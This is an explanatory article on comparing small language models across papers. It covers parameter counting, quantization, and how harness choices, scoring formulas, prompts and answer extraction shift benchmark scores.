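# Comparing small language models across papers: evaluation setups, leaderboards and benchmarks for constrained devices

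## What a small language model is and how its score is produced

A small language model is a language model that fits on a phone, a laptop, a single-board computer such as the Raspberry Pi, or one modest graphics card. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. To produce a reply, a program chooses a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the reply is complete. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it multiplies its input by. They store what it has learned, and a model's size normally means how many of them it has. The models behind the big commercial chatbots run in data centres, while small models are somewhat less capable but can run where memory, speed and energy are limited. Developers choose among small models largely by published test scores, but researchers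 run the tests differently from paper to paper.

Researchers have not agreed on a size limit for small language models. *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys 68 models and sets the range at 100 million to 5 billion parameters, which suits devices from smartwatches to tablets. Other papers allow 7 or even 10 billion. Many people already have a small model without having looked for one, since Chrome, Edge and Opera all give access to a local model and recent Google and Samsung phones have one built in (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

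People accept a weaker model for practical reasons. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileMoE*, a paper from Meta, name low latency, cost and privacy, since the text never has to leave the device and nobody pays for a server. A local model also works without a connection. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), Thinking Machines describes taking its new laptop model on a flight, where it wrote a playable flight simulator offline. Researchers use small models for a different reason: they have enough computing power to study them in detail. The nonprofit institute Ai2 built its newest family after researchers asked for open models to study on modest hardware, and according to *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest one takes about a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

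Olmicro came out on 30 November 2026 in five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. All five are base models, which continue text and have not been trained for conversation. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family, also from 2026, includes chat-tuned versions. Its two smallest models, E2B and E4B, are for phones and browsers, and the three larger ones (12B, 26B A4B and 31B) are for laptops and workstations. Alibaba's Qwen3 dates from 2025 and has newer successors, but it still appears in many comparisons.

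### Which parameters count

The "2B" in Gemma 4 E2B refers to its "effective" parameters. Google DeepMind's model card lists 2.3 billion of these, or 5.1 billion parameters with embeddings included. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a fragment of text inside the network. Most models have one table of embeddings, at the input. E2B also has a small embedding for every fragment at each of its 35 layers. The technical post *Gemma 4* (2026) gives the dimensions of this extra table as 262,144 fragments by 256 numbers by 35 layers. That makes about 2.35 billion parameters, which is most of the difference between the two counts. For each fragment, the device fetches only 8,960 of these parameters and does very little arithmetic with them, but the full table still takes up space. Google's documentation lists the memory for loading E2B as 11.4 GB with 16-bit weights, whereas 2.3 billion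 parameters alone would need 4.6 GB.

Mixture-of-experts models have a wider gap between total and active parameters. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all its layers' weights for every fragment of text. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each fragment. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 128 experts and runs eight, plus one that is always on, so only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active for each fragment. All the experts have to stay in memory because the router may pick different ones for the next fragment.

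Chen and colleagues design their phone models around two rules that settle which number matters for what:

- Memory for the weights, in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8
- Operations per fragment ≈ 2 × active parameters

The 2 in the second rule counts one multiplication and one addition per weight. Memory use depends on total parameters, and computation depends on active parameters. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) collects the official counts for several current models. The results below apply the two rules to those counts at 4 bits per weight, using the effective count for E2B in place of the active one.

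| Model | Total parameters | Active or effective | Weights at 4 bits | Operations per fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | 2.3 billion | 2.6 GB | 4.6 billion |
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion | 4.1 GB | 16.4 billion |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 12.6 GB | 7.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 15.3 GB | 6.6 billion |

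Whether Qwen3-30B-A3B is smaller than Qwen3-8B depends on whether size is measured by arithmetic or memory. It does two-fifths of the arithmetic but needs nearly four times the memory. It will not load on a phone, where Chen and colleagues put the memory available to an app at roughly 5 GB. On a laptop with enough memory, it could easily be the faster of the two.

The memory column gives the minimum each model needs. Google's estimates, which include loading overhead, are 2.9 GB for E2B and 14.4 GB for the 26B model. A running model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far, and the cache grows in proportion to the text's length. In the smallest MobileMoE design, which has 20 layers, the 8-bit cache for a text of 8,192 fragments takes about 84 MB, compared with roughly 650 MB for the 4-bit weights.

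A model's active parameter count is no longer always a single number. Inkling 2 Mini sends every text fragment through its middle layers three times. Thinking Machines reports 26.4 billion total parameters, 3.4 billion active parameters, and 5.4 billion "weight activations", which include the repeats, but lists the 5.4 billion figure in the "activated" row of its comparison table. The testing company Artificial Analysis also gives 5.4 billion as the active count in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), and adds that a text fragment uses 3.1 billion unique weights. A chart of active parameters could therefore place the model at 3.1, 3.4 or 5.4 billion.

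The total parameter count does not decide what fits on a phone either, because the number of bits per weight can vary. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model, about 54 GB at 16 bits, reduced to 3.9 GB to fit an iPhone 17 Pro. A less compressed version takes 5.9 GB, as does its latest successor, released on 24 November 2026 and described in PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*. Bonsai 27B has more than five times as many parameters as Lu and colleagues' limit for a small language model, yet its 3.9 GB version takes less memory than Qwen3-8B does at 4 bits. Someone with a particular device needs to know how many gigabytes a model occupies there and how much work it does per fragment, and may not be able to tell either from the parameter count in the model's name.

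### One question, from test item to ranking

Size says what a model costs to run. What it can do is a matter for benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a rule for marking replies. ARC-Challenge, for example, has multiple-choice science questions, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems in arithmetic. The program that puts the items to the model and computes the score is a harness; EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness and Stanford's HELM are two that many papers use. Manik and Wang divide the work into five stages: preparing the data, building the prompt, running the model, extracting the answer and aggregating the marks. One made-up item is enough to go through them all:

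> Which of these conducts electricity best? (A) a glass rod (B) a copper wire (C) a rubber band (D) a wooden spoon

The answer is B. A model that guessed at random would get 25% of such four-option items right, so a score below this chance level is no evidence that the model can answer the questions.

An evaluator first chooses which benchmark items to use. Manik and Wang ran 238 questions per benchmark in one version of their study and up to 500 in another, and saved the list of items so that others could run the same ones.

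Next the harness puts the question into a prompt, the full text that goes into the model. The prompt may contain just the question and a short instruction, which is called zero-shot prompting. It may also include a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, to show the model what kind of answer to give. Lu and colleagues used five because that was the most common setting among the models they tested. The prompt may also ask the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This can be combined with few-shot examples whose solutions include reasoning.

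A prompt for a chat-tuned model also has to be put into the model's chat template, the fixed layout of the conversations it was trained on, which uses special markers to show where the user's message begins and ends. In Gemma 4, the template also controls reasoning. A marker at the start of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) turns on a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its thoughts before the answer. According to Google DeepMind, when this mode is off, the larger Gemma 4 models still produce an empty thought block before the answer, while E2B and E4B do not. A harness written for one of these output formats can mishandle the other.

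A tokenizer cuts the prompt into the fragments mentioned above, called tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each has a number in the model's vocabulary. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. Model families have different vocabularies, so the copper-wire question may be more tokens for one model than for another.

Developers usually publish a model's weights at 16-bit precision, and Manik and Wang tested at 16 bits on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Someone with a phone will more likely use a version quantized to 4 bits, which saves memory but may change some answers. At any precision, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An evaluation can turn those probabilities into an answer in two quite different ways.

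The first is likelihood scoring. The harness looks up how probable the model finds each of the options and takes the highest. Suppose that after the word "Answer:" the model gives 0.20 to the token "A", 0.45 to "B", 0.10 to "C" and 0.05 to "D". The remaining 0.20 belongs to all other tokens, and the harness ignores it. B wins, and the model has not written a word. A harness can also compare the options' full texts. It then adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

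log P("a copper wire") = log P("a") + log P("copper", given "a") + log P("wire", given "a copper")

Every extra token adds another negative number to an option's score, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so some harnesses divide by length. Lu and colleagues used likelihood scoring on all ten of their benchmarks. This method takes little compute, always yields an answer, and works for base models that cannot follow an instruction. But it leaves no room for a chain of thought, and it differs from how people use chatbots.

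Generative scoring is closer to real use because the model writes a reply and the harness marks the answer in it. The reply depends on the decoding settings, which determine how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs can give different replies. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind recommends sampling at temperature 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and limiting the draw to the 64 most likely tokens, then to the most likely of those that together make up 95% of the probability. A harness also sets a maximum length. Manik and Wang stopped every reply at 256 tokens on one of their benchmarks, which leaves no answer to mark if the model has not reached one by then.

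The next step is answer extraction, in which a rule finds the final answer in the model's reply. This is easy if the model writes "B" or "The answer is B", but correct replies in other forms can be marked wrong. Suppose the correct option is B, copper wire, and the model writes "A copper wire conducts best." A rule that takes the first standalone capital letter will record option A. A rule that looks for the words "The answer is" will find no answer, and most harnesses also mark a missing answer as wrong.

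A right answer counts 1 and a wrong one 0, and the average over all items is the accuracy. With 238 items, each one is worth about 0.4 percentage points. A paper that uses several benchmarks usually averages their scores and ranks the models by the result. Ai2 gives Olmicro 2.7B an average of 56.5 over five groups of tasks and SmolLM3 3B, a similar model from Hugging Face, 56.7. SmolLM3 therefore ranks one place higher, but the 0.2-point difference depends on all the choices described above, from the selection of items to the method of averaging.

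The evaluation setup is everything that affects a model's score apart from the model itself: items, prompt, decoding settings, scoring rule, precision, software and hardware. Manik and Wang tested seven models on four benchmarks with three kinds of prompt, which gave 84 accuracies, three for each model on each benchmark. None of the three is the model's definitive score, because a score depends on both the model and the setup.

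People often quote scores as if they depended only on the model, and developers' own tables make this easy to do. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Google DeepMind reports 43.4% for Gemma 4 E2B, a phone model, and 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B, a previous-generation model many times its size. But the Gemma 3 column is labeled "no think" and the Gemma 4 columns are not, so the newer model probably reasoned in writing before it answered and the older one did not. We can't tell from these two scores how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the reasoning. Thinking Machines warns under its charts of coding scores that "Evaluation setups vary by model," and the same warning would fit almost any table that combines scores from several papers. Scores from different papers can be compared if the setups match, or if someone has measured how much the differences in setup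 affect the scores.

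## How scoring programs give one benchmark different results

Two people can run the same model on the same questions and report accuracies 15 points apart, because different harnesses can compute accuracy differently. Much of the discrepancy comes from likelihood scoring, where results depend on which pieces of text the harness compares and how it adjusts for their length.

### From probabilities to a chosen answer

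The copper-wire question showed the two basic forms of likelihood scoring. In letter scoring, the prompt lists the lettered options and the harness compares only the letters' probabilities, which takes one run of the network.

Text scoring, which researchers usually call the cloze format, leaves the options out of the prompt. The harness puts each option's text after "Answer:" in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Let log P(a | q) stand for this sum, where a is the option and q the question. Harnesses have several ways of correcting it for length. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the formulas that the LM Evaluation Harness, which they develop, can use:

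- per token: log P(a | q) ÷ number of tokens in a
- per byte: log P(a | q) ÷ number of bytes in a (for plain English text, the number of characters)
- mutual information: log P(a | q) − log P(a | "Answer:")

The mutual-information formula measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer option, so an option doesn't score lower just because its words are rare.

This invented example uses the question "What is the main cause of the tides?" Its character counts include the space before each option.

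| Option | Tokens | Characters | Sum | Per token | Per character | Log P after "Answer:" alone | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wind | 1 | 5 | −3.0 | −3.00 | −0.60 | −7.0 | 4.0 |
| the moon's gravity | 4 | 19 | −4.8 | −1.20 | −0.25 | −12.0 | 7.2 |
| the heat of the sun | 5 | 20 | −5.5 | −1.10 | −0.28 | −10.0 | 4.5 |

Each method selects the answer with the highest number in its column. The model and its probabilities are the same in all four cases, but the plain sum gives "the wind", dividing by tokens gives "the sun", and both dividing by characters and mutual information give "the moon", which is correct.

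Real benchmarks are just as sensitive. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) applied all four formulas to 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies on OpenBookQA (elementary science), HellaSwag (choosing how a short description continues) and ARC-Easy (school science).

| Benchmark | Sum | Per token | Per character | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
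| OpenBookQA | 33.0% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% | 70.0% |

The mutual information formula gives the highest score on OpenBookQA by ten points and the lowest on ARC-Easy by more than six. The choice of formula can also change how models rank. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama3-8B leads OLMo-7B-0424 by 10.7 points with division by character count but trails it by 0.5 with mutual information.

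Some of these effects are accidents. BoolQ has only two answers, "yes" and "no", and each is a single token, so there is no length to correct for. But "yes" has one more letter, and dividing a negative score by a larger length brings it closer to zero. Dividing by the number of characters therefore gives "yes" a small advantage, and Pythia-1B gains 4.5 points.

### Three programs for MMLU

The best-known example of scoring programs disagreeing involves MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's Harness, while Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares these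 two programs and Stanford's HELM on the same models.

The three programs used almost identical prompts, with five solved examples followed by the question, the lettered options and "Answer:". Berkeley's and HELM's prompts opened with a sentence naming the subject, which the Harness left out. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and the Harness also put "Choices:" before the options.

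The programs differed more in how they scored the model's output. Berkeley's program compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored all other tokens. HELM had the model generate an answer and checked whether it was the right letter. If the most probable token was "Zygote", to use Hugging Face's example, HELM marked the answer wrong, whereas Berkeley's program still gave a point if the right letter ranked above the other three. The January 2023 version of the Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of a letter and the option's text.

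| Model | HELM | Harness (January 2023) | Berkeley original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.471 | 0.377 | 0.470 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.351 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.350 | 0.254 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.275 | 0.340 | 0.269 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.262 |

HELM and the Berkeley program gave scores that differed by at most 2.4 points. The Harness scored LLaMA-65B 15 points lower and ranked Falcon-40B first. It also gave the weakest models higher scores, with GPT-NeoX-20B rising from roughly chance level to 33%. Someone choosing between LLaMA-7B and Falcon-7B, two of the three smallest models in the table, would have reached opposite conclusions from HELM and the Harness, because LLaMA-7B led by 6.1 points under HELM and trailed by 0.8 under the Harness.

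The Harness differed in both prompt and scoring, so the table alone cannot show which mattered more. Biderman and colleagues later kept the MMLU prompt fixed, with the lettered options in view, and changed only whether the program compared the options' letters or their texts. Switching from letters to texts lowered Mistral-7B's score from 58.6% to 48.3% and raised Falcon-7B's from 25.4% to 29.1%.

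The contributor ollmer then rewrote the Harness's MMLU test to resemble the Berkeley program and match its scores, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. MMLU scores from the early 2023 Harness and the updated version are therefore different measurements, although both are labeled "MMLU" and "LM Evaluation Harness". A paper that says only "we used the LM Evaluation Harness" omits the version number, and in this case the version changed scores by up to 15 points.

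### Knowing the answer but not the letter

To get a question right under letter scoring, a model has to pick the right option and also link it to its letter. A weak base model may fail at the linking even when it has the knowledge. Gu and colleagues scored their 15 models both ways, with five solved examples in every prompt. Five of the models are enough to show the pattern:

| Model | ARC-Easy, letters | ARC-Easy, text | MMLU, letters | MMLU, text |
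|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0% | 63.4% | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 24.3% | 69.5% | 26.2% | 33.6% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6% | 75.3% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 92.4% | 86.6% | 66.6% | 51.1% |

Falcon-7B answers four out of five ARC-Easy questions correctly under text scoring but does no better than guessing under letter scoring. It scores 5 points higher than StableLM2-1.6B, a model less than a quarter of its size, under text scoring and 44 points lower under letter scoring.

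Small models are more likely to score lower with answer letters than with answer text, but size is not the only factor. Qwen2-0.5B scores higher on MMLU with letters, while Falcon-7B, which has 14 times as many parameters, scores higher with text. Training seems to matter more. When Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 at successive points in training, its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance level until the model had seen about 400 billion tokens, then rose well past its text score.

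Text scoring underrates strong models. Llama3-70B gets 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when scored on answer letters and 69.0% when scored on answer text. In text scoring, the prompt leaves out the other options, so the model cannot compare them, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. Reporting only text scores therefore understates the gap between strong and weak models, but reporting only letter scores makes some weak models look less knowledgeable than they are.

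GPT-NeoX-20B gets 72.4% on ARC-Easy when scored on the answer text and 26.5% when scored on the answer letter. Biderman and colleagues point out that if letter scoring had been standard when the model came out, researchers might well have decided that its training data were worthless and spent a lot of time looking for a fault that did not exist.

The choice of format still affects the scores of newer models. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters and found that the better format depends heavily on the task. Without solved examples, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with text on ARC-Challenge, but 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with text on HellaSwag. Text probably works better on HellaSwag because picking a natural continuation is very close to what language models learn in training.

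For the smallest models, the answer format that scores higher on a task can depend on how many examples the prompt includes. With no examples, Llama-3.2-1B scores 67.4% on ARC-Easy with letters and 55.0% with text. With five examples, it scores 46.0% with letters and 68.8% with text.

### OLMES, a standard that uses both formats

Gu and colleagues, mostly at Ai2, wrote the OLMES standard because papers were comparing scores measured in different ways. For Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, the Open LLM Leaderboard reported 60.2% and Meta's model card 78.6%. Both called the test "25-shot", meaning the prompt included 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard scored the text of each answer choice and Meta scored its letter. On the leaderboard, Llama3-8B was about equal to Llama2-13B, which scored 59.4%, but by Meta's figures it was 11 points ahead.

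OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and fixes nearly everything an evaluator might otherwise choose:

- The prompt format is exact, down to a space before each option letter. Many tokenizers treat "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens, and the space makes the letter in the list the same token as the letter in the answer.
- Every prompt contains the same five solved examples, picked by hand so that the correct letters are balanced.
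- If a benchmark has more than 1,500 questions, the evaluator draws 1,000 with a fixed random seed. MMLU is an exception and runs in full.
- Text scoring uses one length formula per benchmark: mutual information for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, the plain sum for BoolQ and WinoGrande, and division by characters for the other five.
- Each model takes each benchmark with letters and with text, and the higher score counts.

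Of these rules, the last helps small models the most. Scored on answer letters alone, StableLM2-1.6B averages 58.1% over the ten benchmarks and Falcon-7B averages 33.8%. Under OLMES they average 65.1% and 66.9%, a much more believable result for two models that know about the same amount.

Ai2 has continued to use and extend the standard. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compares base models on a larger OLMES suite that includes questions with written answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) replaces that suite with a new collection, OlmoBaseEval, which has separate groups of tasks for mathematics and code.

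The original ten-benchmark OLMES standard is also used outside Ai2. In *OPEN-1B*, a paper from the company Gensyn, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their own model of about a billion parameters with OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on ten times as much data. To save computation, they reported only letter scores on MMLU, which were 25.9% for Open-1B and 26.9% for OLMo 2 1B. Both are close to chance, so they are of almost no use for comparing the models. On the OLMES average, OLMo 2 1B scored clearly higher, with 61.5% against 50.1% for Open-1B.

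In the same table, Open-1B has an unexpected ten-point lead over OLMo 2 1B on ARC-Challenge, 36.2% to 26.1%, which probably comes from the scoring. Donaghy and colleagues took the OLMo 2 figure from an earlier report, and it is so close to chance that it is probably a letter score. The Open-1B figure is the better of its scores in two formats. A standard is named above the table, but the one column whose numbers came from elsewhere probably doesn't follow it.

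### Perplexity has the same problem

Perplexity looks safer than accuracy, since there are no options and no letters. It measures how well a model predicts a given text, and lower is better. The program adds up the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens, which gives the total loss, and then computes:

- perplexity = exp(total loss ÷ N)

The trouble is N, which can be the number of tokens, words or bytes. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, give two values for each of two models on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

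| Model | Loss divided by tokens | Loss divided by words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

For each model, the total loss is identical in both columns, but it is divided by a different count. The difference matters for small models because papers on quantization often use perplexity to show how little compression has degraded a model. The evaluation scripts for GPTQ, a widely used compression method, divide by tokens, while the Harness reports perplexity per word and per byte. If someone compresses Llama-2-7B, measures 6.0 per token, and compares that with the original's 8.79 per word, the compressed model will seem to predict text far better than the original.

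Even if every paper divided by tokens, results for different model families would not be comparable, because their tokenizers split text differently. The two columns imply that Llama-2's tokenizer produces about 1.28 tokens per word of this text and OPT's about 1.05. Bits per byte, which is the total loss ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2), avoids this problem because the number of bytes in a text does not depend on the tokenizer.

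A scoring program needs a rule for documents longer than a model can process at once. The Harness cuts them into separate pieces. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because little text comes before them. A model that can process longer pieces has fewer such tokens, so its perplexity is lower.

### Should everyone use one program?

The obvious remedy is to run every model through the same program. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) did this with 25 models, giving each the same five examples per subject and having it write the letter of its answer. The resulting scores differed from the developers' own by up to 5 points. Mistral 7B led Microsoft's Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, by 60.1% to 56.7% in the developers' figures, but Phi-2 led by 58.4% to 56.6% under HELM. Anyone who chose Mistral 7B because of the published scores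 would have used more memory without getting a higher score on this test under HELM.

The objection is that using a fixed program doesn't make the comparison neutral. A program that reads only answer letters will always rank Falcon-7B near the bottom. Mai and Liang could not keep their prompts completely fixed either, because Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

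When choosing defaults for the Harness, Biderman and colleagues give first priority to whatever the people who train language models agree on, partly because these people are hard to persuade and often publish scores for models nobody else can run. But this leaves much of the decision to people who have an interest in high scores.

Hugging Face considered choosing the program that gave the highest average, to bring out as much of the models' ability as possible. But comparing only the four answer letters rules out every other reply in advance, which may help weak models too much.

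Lee and colleagues argue that any fixed format underestimates models, and they trained a classifier to choose between the letter and text formats for each question. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 76.7% to 88.4% on PIQA, a two-option test of practical physical knowledge. This gain is hard to accept because, by the paper's description, the classifier's input includes the index of the answer, which would let it use the answer key to choose a format.

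The numbers fit that explanation closely. When it answers with letters, Llama-3.2-1B scores 49% on PIQA, as it would if it always gave the same letter. A classifier that had the answer key could use letters when that letter was right and text otherwise, scoring about 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.77 = 0.88. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 72%, and Lee and colleagues report 71.8%. With their classifier, Qwen3 0.6B even beats Qwen3 8B Base on WinoGrande, by 81.2% to 71.3%. Their measurements of the gap between formats still stand because they do not depend on the classifier.

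OLMES is the better compromise because it tests every model with the same two formats, chosen in advance, and uses the higher score. Gu and colleagues refuse to add formats for models that can only handle, say, options numbered 1 and 2. This seems right, because letting each model have its own format would again make scores hard to compare. The drawback is that the higher score doesn't show which format produced it.

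A developer who will train a base model further can reasonably use the higher score, because the model has the knowledge and may still learn to answer with letters. A developer whose app needs the model to reply with a letter needs to know whether it can, which a high text score doesn't show. The most useful table would give both scores for every model, all from the same named version of one scoring program.

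## How prompt wording, chat templates and answer extraction change scores

In generative scoring, a program has to find the answer in the model's written reply. If it misses a correct answer, the score drops. In one experiment, five small models lost an average of 65 points on a science benchmark this way, and better answer extraction from the same replies recovered nearly all of those points.

### From a written reply to a mark

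The simplest extraction rule reads only the first character of the reply. A more careful one searches for phrases such as "the correct answer is" and, if it finds none, takes the last standalone letter. Constrained decoding makes the search unnecessary because the harness blocks every token except A, B, C and D.

Answer extraction can go wrong when the extraction rule doesn't match the format requested in the prompt. Suppose the prompt for the copper-wire question includes an instruction to reason, and the model writes "Copper is a metal, so the answer is B." A rule that reads the first character records C, the rubber band.

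The chat template can also lower a score. A chat-tuned model that gets a question without the markers it saw in training may continue the text with another question instead of an answer. With the markers, the same model may answer in a full sentence that the extractor can't read.

The token limit can also cut off a reply before the model gives its answer. With a limit of 32 tokens, a model that goes through the options one by one may still be explaining why glass is an insulator when the harness stops it.

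Each of these cases usually scores 0, the same as a model that has wrongly learned that rubber conducts best. The average score doesn't show which of these happened.

### Reasoning marked by its first character

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how much such a mismatch can lower scores. They ran 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their main results cover the ten chat-tuned models, and the extraction experiment covers five of those. The benchmarks were SST-2 (whether a film review is positive or negative), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), AG News (the topic of a news story), ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten answer options. For each benchmark, every model answered the same 500 questions under five prompts, with greedy decoding and 16-bit weights.

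On the two question-answering benchmarks, the prompts differed as follows:

- the question, then an instruction to answer with only the letter
- the permitted letters first, then the question, then "Correct answer letter:"
- three solved examples before the question
- the question and "The answer is:", with no instruction
- a request to think step by step and put the letter on the last line

Replies could be up to 32 tokens long under the first four prompts and up to 256 under the last. The extraction rule took the first character if it was a valid option letter, and otherwise looked for a letter on its own line. This works well enough when the model replies "B". When the model reasons first, its reply tends to start with a word like "The", "Looking" or "Let" and give the answer inside a later sentence, where the rule doesn't find it.

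Karmakar and Chatterjee then repaired the marking in two ways without asking for new reasoning. They searched the saved replies for phrases like "Final answer:", and separately they added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and used constrained decoding to get one more letter. These are the ARC-Challenge results:

| Model | Average of the other four prompts | Reasoning, first character | Reasoning, phrase search | Reasoning, constrained decoding |
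|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |
| Mean | 79.6% | 14.2% | 75.5% | 80.8% |

Under the first-character rule, all five models score below the 25% chance level, and Gemma-3-4B ranks first, although it ranks last with the ordinary prompts. These scores look implausible enough that a careful evaluator would investigate.

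Errors from the phrase search are harder to notice because every score looks plausible. It ranks Qwen-2.5-7B last of the five models with 71.0%, whereas constrained decoding ranks it first with 89.6%. On some questions, Qwen had repeated "B. B. B." or reached the 256-token limit, and the search picked up an early letter instead of the final answer. A reader who saw only the phrase-search scores would reject the best model.

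Constrained decoding overcorrects slightly, because it gives a model whose reasoning was cut off an extra chance to answer. The phrase search better measures what the first rule missed, and it recovers 61 of the 65 points. It's also risky to conclude from Gemma-3-4B's 78.6% that reasoning helped, since its low average over the other prompts is partly due to a very low score on at least one of them.

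The prompt and rule in this experiment obviously don't belong together, but the same mismatch can easily happen by accident when someone edits a prompt without changing the scoring code. Extractors also fail in less obvious ways, and Hugging Face had to correct the mathematics scores on its leaderboard with a better extractor, Math-Verify.

### Reading a model's confidence

Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked each model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and again the prompt wording affected how often they could read the answer. On SST-2, Mistral-7B gave a readable number at least 94% of the time with three of the prompts, but only 0.2% of the time with the plain letter-or-label instruction. With that instruction, asking for a percentage instead raised the rate to 32.4% on SST-2, and from 20.6% to 77.6% on ARC-Challenge.

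The readable confidence scores were of little use on hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, the five main models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy.

An evaluator can calculate confidence from the token probabilities instead of using the number the model writes, but there are two ways to do it. In the earlier copper-wire example, the model gave 0.45 to "B" and 0.80 to the four letters together. Its confidence in B is 0.45 if all tokens count, or 0.45 ÷ 0.80 = 0.56 if only the letters do. Researchers summarize such numbers as expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Switching definitions of confidence changed this error by an average of 0.149. For Mistral-7B on SST-2 with the reasoning prompt, the error was 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other, so two papers could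 reach opposite conclusions about the model's calibration from the same run.

### Prompt spread

Even when the extractor suits the prompt, wording alone can change a score. Prompt spread is a model's best accuracy minus its worst on one benchmark when only the prompt varies. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed it over four prompts. They left out the prompt that asks for reasoning because they had traced the collapse in its scores to how the answers were marked. The spreads below are in percentage points.

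| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 billion | 20.2 | 11.0 | 41.4 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.0 billion | 29.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 39.8 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 billion | 2.8 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 27.0 | 11.0 | 53.6 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
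| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 8.4 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 billion | 45.6 | 25.4 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B | 7.0 billion | 91.6 | 53.8 | 75.4 | 56.8 | 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 50.0 | 25.4 | 37.4 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 9.6 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

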